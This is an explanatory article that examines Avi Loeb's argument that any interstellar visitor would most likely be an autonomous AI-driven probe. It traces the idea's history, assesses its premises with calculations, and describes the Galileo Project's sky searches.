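# Avi Loeb's argument that interstellar visitors would most likely be AI-driven probes

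## What does Loeb claim, and where does the idea come from?

Avi Loeb, an astrophysicist at Harvard University, argues that if something made by another civilization ever comes near Earth, it will probably be a machine that runs itself with artificial intelligence (AI), with nobody aboard. He has made this argument since 2021 in essays, a short technical paper, a popular book and many interviews. Most of the ideas behind it are older, some by sixty years.

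*How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, an essay that Scientific American published in July 2021, is the fullest early statement of Loeb's claim that visitors would likely be technology that uses AI to make its own decisions. If people ever come across traces of aliens, Loeb wrote, "it will likely be in the form of technology, not biology." Signals from the senders would take so long to arrive that "these objects are likely to act autonomously." He pictured AI systems that could use attached 3-D printers to build copies of themselves on the surfaces of planets.

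An interstellar object could be technology without being run by AI. Voyager 1 will still be technology after drifting between the stars for a billion years, but nothing aboard will be making decisions. In *"Down to Earth" Limits on Unidentified Aerial Phenomena in Ukraine* (2022), Loeb divided extraterrestrial equipment into space trash, which is what Voyager and humanity's other interstellar craft will become, and working equipment, such as autonomous devices with AI. He suspects that trash is more common, since humans throw away far more than they build as scientific instruments. His position is therefore a little weaker than its usual summary. He thinks an object from another civilization would most likely be technology, quite possibly defunct, and that if it still worked, AI would probably be running it.

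Loeb's argument describes what an interstellar visitor would be like if there were one, so a reader who thinks that no visitor has ever come can still accept all of it. The claim that visitors have come, or are here now, needs its own evidence.

Loeb also makes, or comes close to making, factual claims about two kinds of object. The first is interstellar objects, which pass through the solar system too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold them. Astronomers identified the first large one, 'Oumuamua, in 2017. Loeb has argued that it may be artificial, a view that most of his peers reject, according to Scientific American's *Astronomer Avi Loeb Says Aliens Have Visited, and He's Not Kidding*. The second is unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UAP, the current official term for what most people still call UFOs. The term also covers things in space or under water, as the Space.com columnist Leonard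 David explains. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) reviews the government inquiries into UAP reports, from the US Air Force's Project Sign to NASA's independent study, and concludes that none of them found definitive evidence of active alien technology on Earth.

Loeb's 2022 paper shows that the two claims are separate, because it affirms one and undercuts the other. He states in the introduction that a working device in Earth's atmosphere would probably carry no living thing. He then examines a report by astronomers in Ukraine of dark "phantoms" 3 to 12 metres across, moving at up to 15 kilometres per second at distances of up to 10 to 12 kilometres. An object with frontal area *A* moving at a supersonic speed *v* through air of density *ρ* loses energy at a rate of about ½*Aρv*³. For 10 square metres at 10 kilometres per second, in the thin air 10 kilometres up, that is 1.5 terawatts.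 Meteors radiate about a tenth of this power as visible light, so the phantoms should have been brilliant fireballs.

If the observers had overestimated the distance tenfold, though, the object's true size and speed would each be a tenth of their estimates. Its light would be 100,000 times weaker, because the formula multiplies area, which varies with the square of size, by the cube of speed. The object would then be about a metre across or less and moving at 1.5 kilometres per second. Loeb concluded that these were the dimensions and speed of artillery shells.

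### Loeb's positions

Loeb came to the subject from cosmology and the study of black holes. He chaired Harvard's astronomy department from 2011 to 2020 and was the founding director of the university's Black Hole Initiative. In July 2021, the same month as the Scientific American essay, he co-founded the Galileo Project, a research programme that uses scientific instruments to look for extraterrestrial artifacts near Earth. *Overview of the Galileo Project* (2022) describes the search as "agnostic to the outcome" and as covering relics of civilizations that have died out.

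In June 2026 the White House chose Loeb to lead the UAP Science Advisory Council, according to CBS News' *White House UFO council will be led by Harvard professor* (2026), which called him "polarizing." DefenseScoop's *New science advisory council forms to help US government* (2026) reported that the council's researchers would give scientific guidance to the government's UAP investigations, and in particular help agencies judge whether unexplained sightings threaten national security. Loeb told David that the council would concentrate on evidence, instruments, data analysis and standards for collecting data, work that does not presuppose that any UAP comes from another star.

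### How the claim developed

In June 2021, a month before the friend-or-foe essay, Loeb urged scientists to look for relics. His book chapter *Fresh SETI* called them "advanced technological equipment" and proposed using space archaeology to find them. He then wrote regularly about AI. *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb*, a list on his Harvard web page, dates "Will Autonomous AI Systems Replace Astronauts?" to 17 September 2021 and "A.I. Astronauts from Advanced Civilizations," on the website Medium, to 11 October.

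Between those two, Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence* explained where the AI comes from. Loeb wrote that humanity is passing from natural life to technological relics that can outlast it, and that AI systems could cross interstellar space and survive longer than stars. If humanity's future lies in such machines, civilizations that arose around older stars may already have made the same transition. This is an inference from humanity alone, and from a stage humanity has not yet reached. In November 2021, Loeb added in The Debrief, an online magazine, that AI built by humans might be the first to recognise AI sent by others.

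By June 2022 he had connected the idea to sightings on Earth. In *Could UAP Have Kinship to Our AI Systems?*, he suggested that if some UAP are alien AI systems, their appearance in recent government data might be a response to humanity getting close to sentient AI. The Ukraine paper, which followed in October, stated the claim more soberly and gave a mundane explanation for the sightings.

AI is a small part of Loeb's *Interstellar* (August 2023), the book that most readers associate with the argument. None of its ten chapter titles mentions AI; their subjects include telescopes, leaving Earth and a "ladder of civilizations." The book mainly argues for searching, and Undark's *One Man's Hunt for Alien Artifacts* (2023) lists where Loeb wants to look: among interstellar objects, among UFOs in the atmosphere, and on the ground or the sea floor, where relics may have fallen.

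The passages on AI are nonetheless explicit, and EarthSky's *Interstellar, a new book by Avi Loeb* (2023) quotes several at length. Loeb writes that a being able to roam the universe may not be biological, because evolution has not adapted living creatures to travel between stars. He finds it "far more probable that a sentient AI spacecraft would undertake that journey." He also suggests that a human-made AI system might have a closer connection to an alien one than to its makers, and he repeats the idea that UAP, if they are alien AI, may have appeared because humans are close to building sentient machines.

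Most of this had already appeared in Loeb's essays. The passage on travel reuses sentences from the July 2021 essay, and the remark about UAP reworks one from June 2022. But the book claims more than the 2021 essay did by adding the word "sentient", since a machine can steer, repair itself and even copy itself without feeling anything. Loeb's argument that visitors would more likely be machines than living beings does not require them to be sentient.

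In *Interstellar*, Loeb also writes that debris from distant civilizations may have been building up in interstellar space for billions of years. Some may have landed on planets, and it would last best on worlds with little or no atmosphere. According to Publishers Weekly, he also proposes that civilizations may already have left artifacts on Earth. The Space Review noted that he hoped to hold evidence of one before the end of 2023, perhaps with a button to press, though he admitted that the button was unlikely. Most of this discussion concerns debris, which needs no AI. Loeb connects artifacts to AI in his own summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-subscription service. He writes that people are most likely to meet gadgets and adds, "If they are functional, they will have artificial intelligence."

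News coverage spread the claim further and sometimes dropped its conditions. In June 2023 Fox News quoted Loeb from a documentary, *God Vs. Aliens*. He said that electronic devices suit interstellar travel better than living creatures because the trip is so long, and that AI has the patience for it and can lie dormant on the way. "If they visit us," he said, humans could use their own AI to interpret the visitors' AI, and the visitors might feel some kinship with the humans' AI. The article's opening left out the "if" and the "might", reporting that Loeb was predicting that extraterrestrials *will* contact AI before they contact humans. In a later interview with the British channel GB News, which Fox News also reported, Loeb doubted that any spacecraft from another star would carry living creatures, and thought it "more likely, if they are autonomous," that they would have an artificial brain.

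From 2024 on, Loeb wrote increasingly about the machines that humans might send. In a short film for the Museum of Science in Boston, *Can AI Find Life Beyond Earth?* (2024), he described AI that could withstand long journeys, look for life on other worlds, and print copies of things we value from local raw materials, much as a dandelion scatters seeds. In April 2026 he argued for sending AI astronauts to the Moon instead of people. He also applied the idea of AI probes to particular objects. In January 2026 he published "What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?", about the third known interstellar object, which most astronomers consider a comet.

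One late essay is hard to reconcile with the rest. According to IBTimes UK's *Humans May Be 'Autonomous Probes' Created by Aliens, Avi Loeb Claims*, a student asked Loeb in 2026 why nobody sees self-repairing alien probes, and he replied that he deals with such probes every day and that they are called humans. He was half joking, but he also held that whether extraterrestrials had seeded or engineered humans remains an open question. Loeb's usual claim depends on separating technological visitors from biological ones, and the phrase "technology, not biology" no longer separates them if a probe can be a living organism.

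### Older versions of the idea

The modern search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, began with radio. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested that advanced societies might be beaming signals at us on 1,420 megahertz, and the astronomer Frank Drake began building equipment to listen. The conventional approach still looks for radio signals or beacons aimed at Earth. *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (Osmanov, 2019) argues that this severely restricts the search. Researchers now use a wider term, technosignature, for any observable evidence of technology beyond Earth, including signals, waste heat and abandoned spacecraft.

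The idea of sending probes is almost as old as the idea of listening for radio signals. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960), Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford University, started from the radio proposals and suggested that a civilization might send a messenger probe instead. Freitas (1980) later summarised the reasoning in *Interstellar Probes*: signals weaken over interstellar distances, and if intelligent life is rare, a stock of probes might cost less than endless broadcasting.

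*Astronomer Thinks Message Waiting*, a 1960 report in the Press newspaper, describes how the probe would work. It would orbit in silence, draw power from sunlight and scan the radio frequencies. When it picked up a signal, it would send the same signal back on the same frequency. If the planet's inhabitants then repeated the signal, that would show they had noticed the probe, and it would deliver its message. "Such a probe may be here now," Bracewell wrote. His probe already has no crew and acts without instructions from home. The contact procedure takes very little intelligence, just a rule for answering. Composing a message that strangers could understand is harder, but the senders could do much of that before launch.

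Bracewell's senders would have to build every probe themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann provided a way around this. In work on automata published in 1966, after his death, he studied whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Other writers applied the idea to spacecraft. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) defines a von Neumann probe as an uncrewed, self-replicating, AI-controlled craft, which is very close to the visitor Loeb describes. Loeb credits both Bracewell and von Neumann in the 2022 paper, although the date he gives for von Neumann's argument, 1939, is doubtful.

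In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler worked out the consequences of self-replicating probes. A probe reaches a planetary system, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them to other stars, where they do the same. Thirty-seven doublings turn one probe into more than a hundred billion, roughly one for each star in the Galaxy by a low estimate. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the Galaxy this way, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Tipler thought the method so logical and economical that any advanced civilization would adopt it.

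Tipler reasoned that the probes would be here by now and that, since nobody has seen any, no other civilization exists in the Galaxy. Loeb instead takes much the same machines as a reason to start looking. They disagree about whether humanity would already have noticed a probe in the solar system, which depends on its size and activity and on how carefully anyone has searched.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed Tipler's premise. They calculated that unchecked copying could convert the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within 2 million years, and argued that any species clever enough to build such a probe would see the danger and choose not to. *Fermi and Lotka* argues instead that probes would break down and meet hazards as living species do, so their numbers need not grow without limit, and their absence from our records would prove little. This objection helps Loeb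 against Tipler, but it also gives less reason to expect that a probe would have reached us.

The last predecessor is Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy who became NASA's chief historian. In 2003 Dick argued that most intelligence in the universe may by now be machine intelligence, because other civilizations could be far older than ours and culture changes much faster than biology. He called this a postbiological universe. Dick's thesis is about what kind of intelligence is common, whereas Loeb's is about what would travel between stars. Neither claim implies the other, since a civilization of machines might never leave home and living beings could still send machines. Dick acknowledged that his argument lacks deductive rigour, as does the argument that extraterrestrials exist at all, but he wrote that if they do exist, the possibility of a postbiological universe deserves serious study.

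All three parts of the claim were in print by the time Loeb took up the subject. In 2016, *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* already described the role of AI as a recurring topic in SETI. Others have continued to combine the same ideas. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) links Dick's machine intelligence with von Neumann's probes, arguing that such probes would bring their senders the most knowledge.

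Loeb's own contribution is mostly what he adds to the idea. He ties it to objects that telescopes and cameras can examine now, and to a funded project for examining them. He cites the progress of AI on Earth as a reason to find alien AI plausible, a comparison that was weaker in 1960 or 1980. He also proposes that our AI would interpret alien AI, and that the two might recognise each other as kin. Kinship is the least supported of these additions. Two AI systems that arose around different stars would both obey the laws of physics and have been built by somebody, but Loeb gives no further reason to expect either to feel close to the other.

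## Why would machines arrive rather than living beings?

Loeb's argument is informal, but five premises recur in his essays. Three favour machines over living beings: travel between stars takes too long for living beings, machines can endure it, and others will meet whatever lasts and multiplies. The fourth is that most stars are old enough for a civilization there to have had a head start on us, which gives either kind of traveller time to get here. The fifth is that signals are too slow for anyone to steer a probe from home, so a machine would have to make its own decisions.

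### Premise 1: The journey is too long for living beings

In his July 2021 essay in Scientific American, Loeb wrote that an interstellar trip "would necessarily span many generations," since even light takes tens of thousands of years to travel between stars in the Galaxy's disk. That travel time is right for stars on opposite sides of the Galaxy, but light from the Sun reaches the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, in 4.24 years. Whether a ship would need many generations to get there depends on its speed.

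Loeb says a chemical rocket would take about 50,000 years to reach the nearest star, which is right for a craft coasting at 25 kilometres per second. At Voyager 1's 17 kilometres per second, the trip would take about 75,000 years; Cambridge University Press (2026) gives 77,000. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* gives a range of 19,000 to 81,000 years for conventional technology.

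The stars also move during such a long trip. Fermi Explorer, a proposed mission to the neighbouring stars Alpha Centauri A and B, would leave the solar system at 23.64 kilometres per second. At the stars' present distance, the cruise would take about 55,000 years, but they will be more than 6 light-years away when the craft arrives. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) therefore gives a cruise of over 70,000 years.

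Loeb's figures for crossing the Galaxy are less consistent. In The Debrief's *What Came First*, he gave half a billion years by chemical rocket, while Chapman (2024), in *Aliens using AI for space travel*, quotes him as saying about a billion. For a disk 100,000 light-years across, half a billion years means a speed of 60 kilometres per second and a billion years means 30. Only the slower speed is close to the one implied by his 50,000-year trip, though no crew could survive either crossing.

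Much faster travel may be possible. Breakthrough Starshot, a project whose advisory board Loeb chaired, planned to use 100 gigawatts of laser power to push tiny sails to a fifth of the speed of light. The sails would have reached Proxima in about 21 years, well within a human lifetime. The programme is now on hold, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*.

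Mass is the obstacle to sending a crew at Starshot's speed, a fifth of the speed of light. Each Starshot craft would have weighed about as much as a paperclip, whereas *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, a design study by the engineer Andreas Hein, uses a rule of thumb of about 100 tonnes of ship per human. Accelerating 100 tonnes to that speed takes at least 1.9 × 10²⁰ joules, nearly a third of the energy humanity uses in a year, not counting any energy for slowing down at the destination. A civilization with far more energy than ours might consider this practical.

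The premise also assumes that aliens' lives are short compared with the journey. Freethink's *Why aliens are likely to be AI* makes the same case as Loeb, based on the lifespans of animals on Earth, few of which live past 100. According to the article, reaching Alpha Centauri at a tenth of light speed would take about 40 years, most of a human's adult life. Creatures that lived for 10,000 years would spend only a small part of their lives on the trip, but nobody knows whether such creatures exist.

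### Premise 2: Machines can endure the journey

Loeb suggests that AI systems could hibernate between stars and recharge when they come close to one. He gives a rough calculation in The Debrief's *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI?* The starlight reaching each square metre of a probe decreases as 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance from the star. A probe moving at a steady speed *v* spends about *d*/*v* at roughly that distance, so the energy it collects there is proportional to 1/*d*. The midpoint between the Sun and Proxima is about 134,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so a probe collects roughly 100,000 times as much energy at Earth's distance from the Sun as at the midpoint.

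Recharging from sunlight suits slow probes, or fast ones that can brake, because they spend longer near the Sun. At 25 kilometres per second, a probe would take 69 days to travel a distance equal to that between Earth and the Sun. In that time, each square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance receives about 2,300 kilowatt-hours of sunlight. The Sun's pull would speed the probe up and roughly halve both figures. At a fifth of light speed, the same distance takes 42 minutes, and each square metre receives about one kilowatt-hour.

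Loeb takes the calculation as a reason for probes to visit the region where Earth orbits, where they could also split water into hydrogen and oxygen for fuel. He adds that a probe ten times closer to the star might melt. But the 1/*d* rule favours going as close as the hardware allows, and a heat shield lets a probe go much closer. In December 2024 NASA's Parker Solar Probe came within 6.1 million kilometres of the Sun's surface, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025). That is less than half the distance at which Loeb says a probe might melt. A probe that needed only energy would therefore have little reason to stop near Earth.

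Hein estimated the mass of an AI probe with a computer as powerful as a human brain. He assumed this would require 10²⁰ operations per second and about 100 megawatts. With the technology he projected for 2050, the computer would weigh 40 tonnes, its solar cells 100, its radiators another 100 and everything else 20. The total of 260 tonnes is more than the 100 tonnes allowed for each human passenger. Hein expected the AI to become the lighter option between 2050 and 2060 if computing kept improving at its historical pace. Crews are also harder to shrink. He cites an estimate that a voyage lasting many generations would need at least 20,000 people, or 2 million tonnes at the same allowance.

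Hein's design would switch the AI off between stars, where it would have no source of power. He also thought that a machine this complex would need constant maintenance, with robots replacing worn parts. These requirements conflict on a slow trip, because radiation would damage the craft for tens of thousands of years while nothing aboard was running to repair it. Loeb told GB News that energetic particles would kill a biological crew. They also damage electronics, but a dormant machine might still survive the trip better than a living body, because it can carry spare copies of its data and does not have to maintain a metabolism.

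The space age began only in 1957, so no one knows from experience whether electronics can last through an interstellar journey. Voyager 1 has been operating since 1977, but that is only about a thousandth of the time a chemical rocket would need to reach Proxima. It runs on plutonium that loses half its radioactivity every 88 years, so a similar power source would be useless long before arrival.

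### Premise 3: What lasts and multiplies is what others meet

This premise concerns what an observer is likely to encounter, whatever most civilizations choose to send. Systems that last long, repair themselves and make copies will come to outnumber systems that do not. Loeb likened this to natural selection in the 2021 essay. In The Debrief's *Self-Replicating Machines*, he added that many copies protect against any single catastrophe.

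The reasoning is sound and does not depend on guesses about alien motives. But it favours visitors that can last, repair themselves and multiply, whatever they are made of. Bacteria already do all three, while no human-made machine can yet build a copy of itself from raw materials in the wild. Loeb grants that engineers have many steps left, and he calls biology's solution a remarkable accomplishment of natural selection.

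Selection also does not ensure that the probes would keep doing what their makers wanted. In *What Came First*, Loeb imagined copies that change as they meet new environments, including parasites that use living planets to reproduce, much as a virus uses a cell. If nobody has ever built a self-copying probe, this kind of selection has had little effect, and the mix of objects in space would depend mainly on how many of each kind civilizations launched and how long each kind lasts.

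### Premise 4: Others had a head start

Most stars in the Milky Way formed billions of years before the Sun, which is 4.6 billion years old. Spreading across the Galaxy could take much less time. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) cites the astronomer Michael Hart's estimate of 650,000 to 2 million years at a tenth of light speed. Loeb thinks self-copying probes could reach all the habitable planets in the Galaxy within a billion years, even at the speed of chemical rockets.

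An old star may never have had a civilization, though. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce one, and nobody knows how often that happens. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, follows Tipler in using the head start to argue that no older civilizations exist. That argument does not affect Loeb's claim that any visitors would most likely be AI-driven probes.

Loeb also says, in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Who is Avi Loeb?*, that an alien device would probably be far more advanced than human products, because its senders reached us before we reached them. That does not follow for slow objects. If someone finds Voyager 1 near another star a million years from now, it will still be a spacecraft from the 1970s, and its early launch will not show whether its makers were more advanced than its finders.

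### Premise 5: Signal delay forces autonomy

A probe at Proxima Centauri would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth. From the far side of the Galaxy, a signal would take tens of thousands of years each way. Loeb points out in *What Came First* that dangers near a probe would develop much faster than this, so the probe would have to handle them without instructions from its makers.

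This is the firmest of the five premises. Voyager 1 is only about a light-day away, and its 1970s computers already handle some faults without waiting for instructions from Earth. Although the signal delay rules out remote control, a crew of living beings could also make decisions on board.

Autonomy does not require high intelligence. A small probe that flew past a star, took pictures and sent them home could follow fixed rules. Hein thought that building things from local materials might take general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle unfamiliar problems of many kinds, but bacteria build copies of themselves from local materials without thinking. So the signal delay supports "AI" in the sense of a machine that controls itself, but gives much less support to the superhuman AI that Loeb sometimes describes.

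### How much depends on speed

A made-up example, which is not Loeb's, combines the premises about time and endurance. Suppose civilizations launch equal numbers of crewed and machine craft towards a star 4.24 light-years away. Half of the surviving crewed craft fail every 1,000 years, and half of the surviving machines fail every 50,000 years. The fraction still working after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life.

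| Speed | Travel time | Crewed craft still working | Machines still working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 km per second | 50,000 years | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| 0.1% of light speed | 4,240 years | 5% | 94% |
| 1% of light speed | 424 years | 75% | 99.4% |
| 20% of light speed | 21 years | 98.6% | 99.97% |

At the speed of a chemical rocket, crewed craft would have to outnumber machines at launch by more than 500 trillion to one for equal numbers to arrive. At a fifth of light speed, nearly all craft of both kinds would arrive, so the mix of visitors would reflect what civilizations chose to send. They might still send mostly machines because small machines need so much less energy, but that reason has little to do with survival.

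Nobody has measured either half-life. If machines also had a half-life of 1,000 years, they would have no advantage at any speed. With a half-life of 5,000 years, only about one machine in a thousand would survive the slowest trip, but that is still about a trillion times the survival rate of the crews. The argument for machines at low speed therefore holds even if they are not very reliable, as long as they last several times longer than crews.

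The same numbers give less reason to expect that a visitor would still work. If civilizations had launched these machines at a steady rate for the past billion years, and the dead ones kept drifting, only about one in 14,000 would be working now. That share could be much larger if the probes repaired or copied themselves. But Loeb suspects that trash outnumbers working equipment, and in *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI?* he considers the possibility that only one interstellar object in a million is a working device. Fermi Explorer, a probe that humans have planned, would also be dead when it reached Alpha Centauri, because it would lose power once it left the solar system.

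### Travellers that are neither crews nor machines

A generation ship would carry living beings between stars without any individual having to survive the whole trip, because the people who arrive would be descendants of those who left. Their society and life-support system would still have to last the whole way. A trip of 50,000 years would take about 2,000 human generations and last ten times as long as recorded history. At 1% of light speed, the same trip would take about 17 generations, which is much easier to imagine, although *Interstellar Flight* finds that humanity is nowhere near able to send a crew.

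Ships carrying frozen embryos or cells fit Loeb's argument less well, because an AI would be in control, as he expects, but there would also be living things aboard, which he does not expect. Hein mentions proposals to carry human cells to another star and have an AI raise people there. Freethink also considers beings that are part organism and part device. Cowing (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, places the options on a range from settlers and generation ships to autonomous probes.

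Microbes could also cross space without a civilization's involvement. An impact can throw rocks off a planet, and some land on another. In Astronomy's *Did life on Earth come from outer space?* Loeb describes microbes inside such rocks as "small astronauts" that could move between Mars, Earth and Venus. Surviving a trip between stars would be much harder, but he has raised that possibility too. His essays include "Tiny Astronauts in Interstellar Objects" (October 2024) and "Is There Life on 3I/ATLAS?" (February 2026).

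If microbes can travel between stars inside natural rocks, the most common interstellar visitors might be alive and have no technology. This possibility conflicts with Loeb's remark that evolution did not equip biological creatures for interstellar travel, but not with the narrower claim that anything *made by another civilization* would probably be a machine.

### Loeb's living probes

Since 2025 Loeb has questioned whether the best probe would be a machine in the ordinary sense. In January 2025 he published "Is Terrestrial Life a Manifestation of von-Neumann's Self-Replicating Machines of Extraterrestrial Origin?" He had already suggested in *Self-Replicating Machines*, written before *Interstellar* came out in 2023, that an "interstellar gardener" might have seeded life on Earth. He also warned there that some engineered organisms might look just like natural ones, which would make it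 harder to distinguish signs of life from signs of technology.

The biophysicist Robert Endres has considered a similar possibility, that an advanced civilization deliberately seeded Earth. In remarks quoted by David, Endres says the idea complicates the explanation without adding any constraint, and that a natural origin of life remains viable.

In a 2026 essay, Loeb gives an engineering reason for preferring living probes. According to IBTimes UK, he compared AI data centres, which use gigawatts, with the human brain, which uses about 20 watts. A civilization skilled in synthetic biology might therefore grow astronauts that could feed on nutrients from a planet's surface and repair their own injuries. This builds on his earlier point in The Debrief that the power available to a probe would limit its intelligence.

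The comparison overstates the brain's advantage, since a data centre can serve millions of people at once. Today's chips are also a poor guide to what a much older civilization could build. Hein cites a theoretical limit under which a spacecraft using one watt could match the computing of billions of human brains, though physicists dispute such limits and no known design comes close to this one. Living probes would also have trouble during the journey, because tissue needs energy to repair itself and almost none is available between stars. Loeb's warning about energetic particles would apply to engineered bodies as much as to natural ones.

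The living-probe essays contradict the AI claim if "artificial intelligence" means computers, because they give a reason to expect something else. If it means any intelligence that somebody designed, the essays extend the claim, since an engineered organism could also copy itself and act without instructions from home. Under either definition, one can still expect that a visitor's makers would have designed it for the journey, which is a weaker claim than that it would be a machine.

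A machine could also make the crossing and build living things when it arrived, so no tissue would have to be kept alive between stars. Before his book *Extraterrestrial* appeared in 2021, Loeb told The Debrief that some interstellar probes might carry 3-D printers for making "more probes, or even life" from the raw materials of distant planets.

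## What does he say should change in the search and in planning for contact?

Loeb wants astronomers to look for objects as well as listen for signals. In his book chapter *A Fresh Approach to the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, he argues that looking for relics deserves as much money as the search for weakly interacting massive particles, a hypothetical form of dark matter. Breakthrough Listen and the SETI Institute, which both search for signals, are now adding AI agents to their daily work, according to Cowing's *Agentic AI Joins the Search for Extraterrestrial Signals* (2026).

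### Counting objects instead of transmitters

SETI researchers often discuss their chances of success using an equation Frank Drake wrote in 1961. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the number of suitable planets per star, the fractions of those planets on which life, intelligence and radio technology arise, and *L*, the average number of years for which a civilization transmits. The result is the number of civilizations now transmitting in the Galaxy. Loeb objects that most civilizations that ever existed may be dead, and that the equation leaves out anything that arrives after its senders have died.

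If a civilization transmits for 1,000 years and its relics drift intact for a billion, the relics can be found for a million times as long as the signals. But a radio telescope can pick up a strong signal from many light-years away, while a telescope can see sunlight reflected from a small probe only if the probe is fairly near the Sun. The relics' longer lifetime therefore does not by itself make them a better search target.

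The expected number of artifacts in a search is *n* × *V*, where *n* is the number per unit volume of space and *V* is the volume searched. This calculation doesn't require knowing when the makers lived. In Scientific American's *Let’s Search for Alien Probes, Not Just Alien Signals*, Loeb estimated how close the nearest probe would be if each star had produced *N* of them. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, has three stars, so the nearest probe would be closer than Alpha Centauri by a factor of about (3*N*)^(1/3). He wrote that a quadrillion probes per star (10¹⁵) would put one within an astronomical unit, the distance between Earth and the Sun. His formula gives 1.9 astronomical units, close enough for an estimate this rough. A quadrillion one-gram probes would weigh about as much as an asteroid a kilometre across.

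The discovery of 'Oumuamua allows a similar estimate for larger objects. The astronomers Aaron Do, Michael Tucker and John Tonry calculated in 2018 that finding one such object implied a density of about 0.2 per cubic astronomical unit. A sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit has a volume of 4.2 cubic astronomical units, so it would contain 0.8 of these objects on average. A sphere reaching to Neptune's orbit would contain about 23,000.

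No one knows what fraction of these objects is artificial, and it could be zero. If it were one in a million, the share Loeb has considered for working devices, the nearest artificial object would typically be about 106 astronomical units away, more than three times as far as Neptune. The density of these objects is also uncertain, because it is estimated from a single discovery.

If all the objects were artificial, each star would have had to produce more than ten quadrillion of them, most as large as 'Oumuamua, which was about 100 metres long. Loeb avoids such numbers by suggesting that probes need not drift at random. A probe that came almost to rest relative to the Sun would fall towards it, so a much smaller number of probes could end up in the region where Earth orbits. But then astronomers could not infer the number of probes from the density of drifting objects.

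### The Galileo Project

Loeb's Galileo Project carries out this kind of search. According to *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (2025), one branch studies interstellar objects and another watches the sky from the ground. The ground observatories are meant to take a census of whatever crosses the sky. The team learns how birds, aircraft and clouds appear to its instruments, then looks for anything that fits none of the known groups. The planned instruments include infrared, visible and ultraviolet cameras, and sensors for sound, radio waves, magnetic fields, charged particles and weather.

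Domine, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *Commissioning an All-Sky Infrared Camera Array for Detection of Airborne Objects*, tested the first infrared array in Massachusetts. Seven cameras point outwards in a ring and an eighth points straight up. A machine-learning program finds objects in each frame, and a second program links them across frames into trajectories. Between January and May 2024, the seven outward cameras produced 502,015 trajectories. There were probably far fewer objects, because the software broke each true path into about three pieces in tests on synthetic videos.

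The team then ran what it called a toy search for outliers. It divided the length of each trajectory by the straight-line distance between its ends and flagged the 81,873 trajectories with a ratio above 3. Most were clouds, which end up close to where they started. After people checked the images, 144 remained ambiguous. Domine and colleagues think these were probably mundane too, but a single array cannot measure distance, which is needed to work out size and speed. An insect 10 metres away flying at 1 metre per second crosses the view as fast as a craft 10 kilometres away flying at 1 kilometre per second.

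This search was unlikely to find a probe. A craft flying in a straight line at an impossible speed would have had a ratio near 1, so the team would not have flagged it. The array also recorded only 41% of the aircraft that came within range. After allowing for uncertainties, the team could say with 95% confidence only that there were at most 18,271 outliers in the five months.

By October 2026 the project had five sites, including three near Las Vegas that can work together to measure an object's distance. When cameras at two sites see an object at the same moment, it must be where their lines of sight cross. In *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera*, Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 593 aircraft that broadcast their positions and were visible from all three sites. The measured distance was within 5% of the true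 distance for 99% of the aircraft.

One week in May 2026 produced 5.3 million tracks, but only 365 objects were visible from all three sites for long enough to measure their motion reliably. Of these, 301 moved like aircraft, and the team matched 284 of them to known flights. The other 64 were small clouds. None of the 365 objects moved at hypersonic speed or accelerated sharply.

This result applies mainly to large objects. The cameras picked up about half of the aircraft whose wingspan covered 1.8 pixels. An object 1 metre across would cover at least that many pixels only within about 400 metres of a camera, and one 10 metres across only within about 4 kilometres. Since one site is 10 kilometres from the other two, even the 10-metre object would cover fewer than 1.8 pixels from at least one site. A very hot object might be visible from farther away.

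### How much of the solar system has anyone searched?

Space beyond the atmosphere is harder to search. Lazio (2026), in *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, set out to test the hypothesis that at least one extraterrestrial object is in the solar system today. He could not rule it out, and concluded that existing data allow "only extremely crude upper limits." Even the best images of many worlds would miss large structures:

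| Body | Size of the smallest details in the best images |
| --- | --- |
| Moon | about 0.5 m over part of the surface, 100 m everywhere |
| Mars | about 1 m over 1% of the surface, 100 m everywhere |
| Venus | 120 to 300 m |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Saturn's moons | about 1 km |
| Neptune's moon Triton | 3 km over a third of the surface |
| Uranus's moons | 10 km or more over part of their surfaces |

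In *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026) also note that most surfaces lack images sharp enough to rule out artifacts. They add that this argument does not show that any artifacts exist.

Seeing an object is also much easier than recognising it as artificial. Lazio imagines a perfectly reflective sail, one square kilometre in area and about as far from the Sun as Jupiter. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, could detect it easily. But astronomers expect Rubin to raise the number of known asteroids in the main belt alone to more than a million, and the sail would look like another point of light among them.

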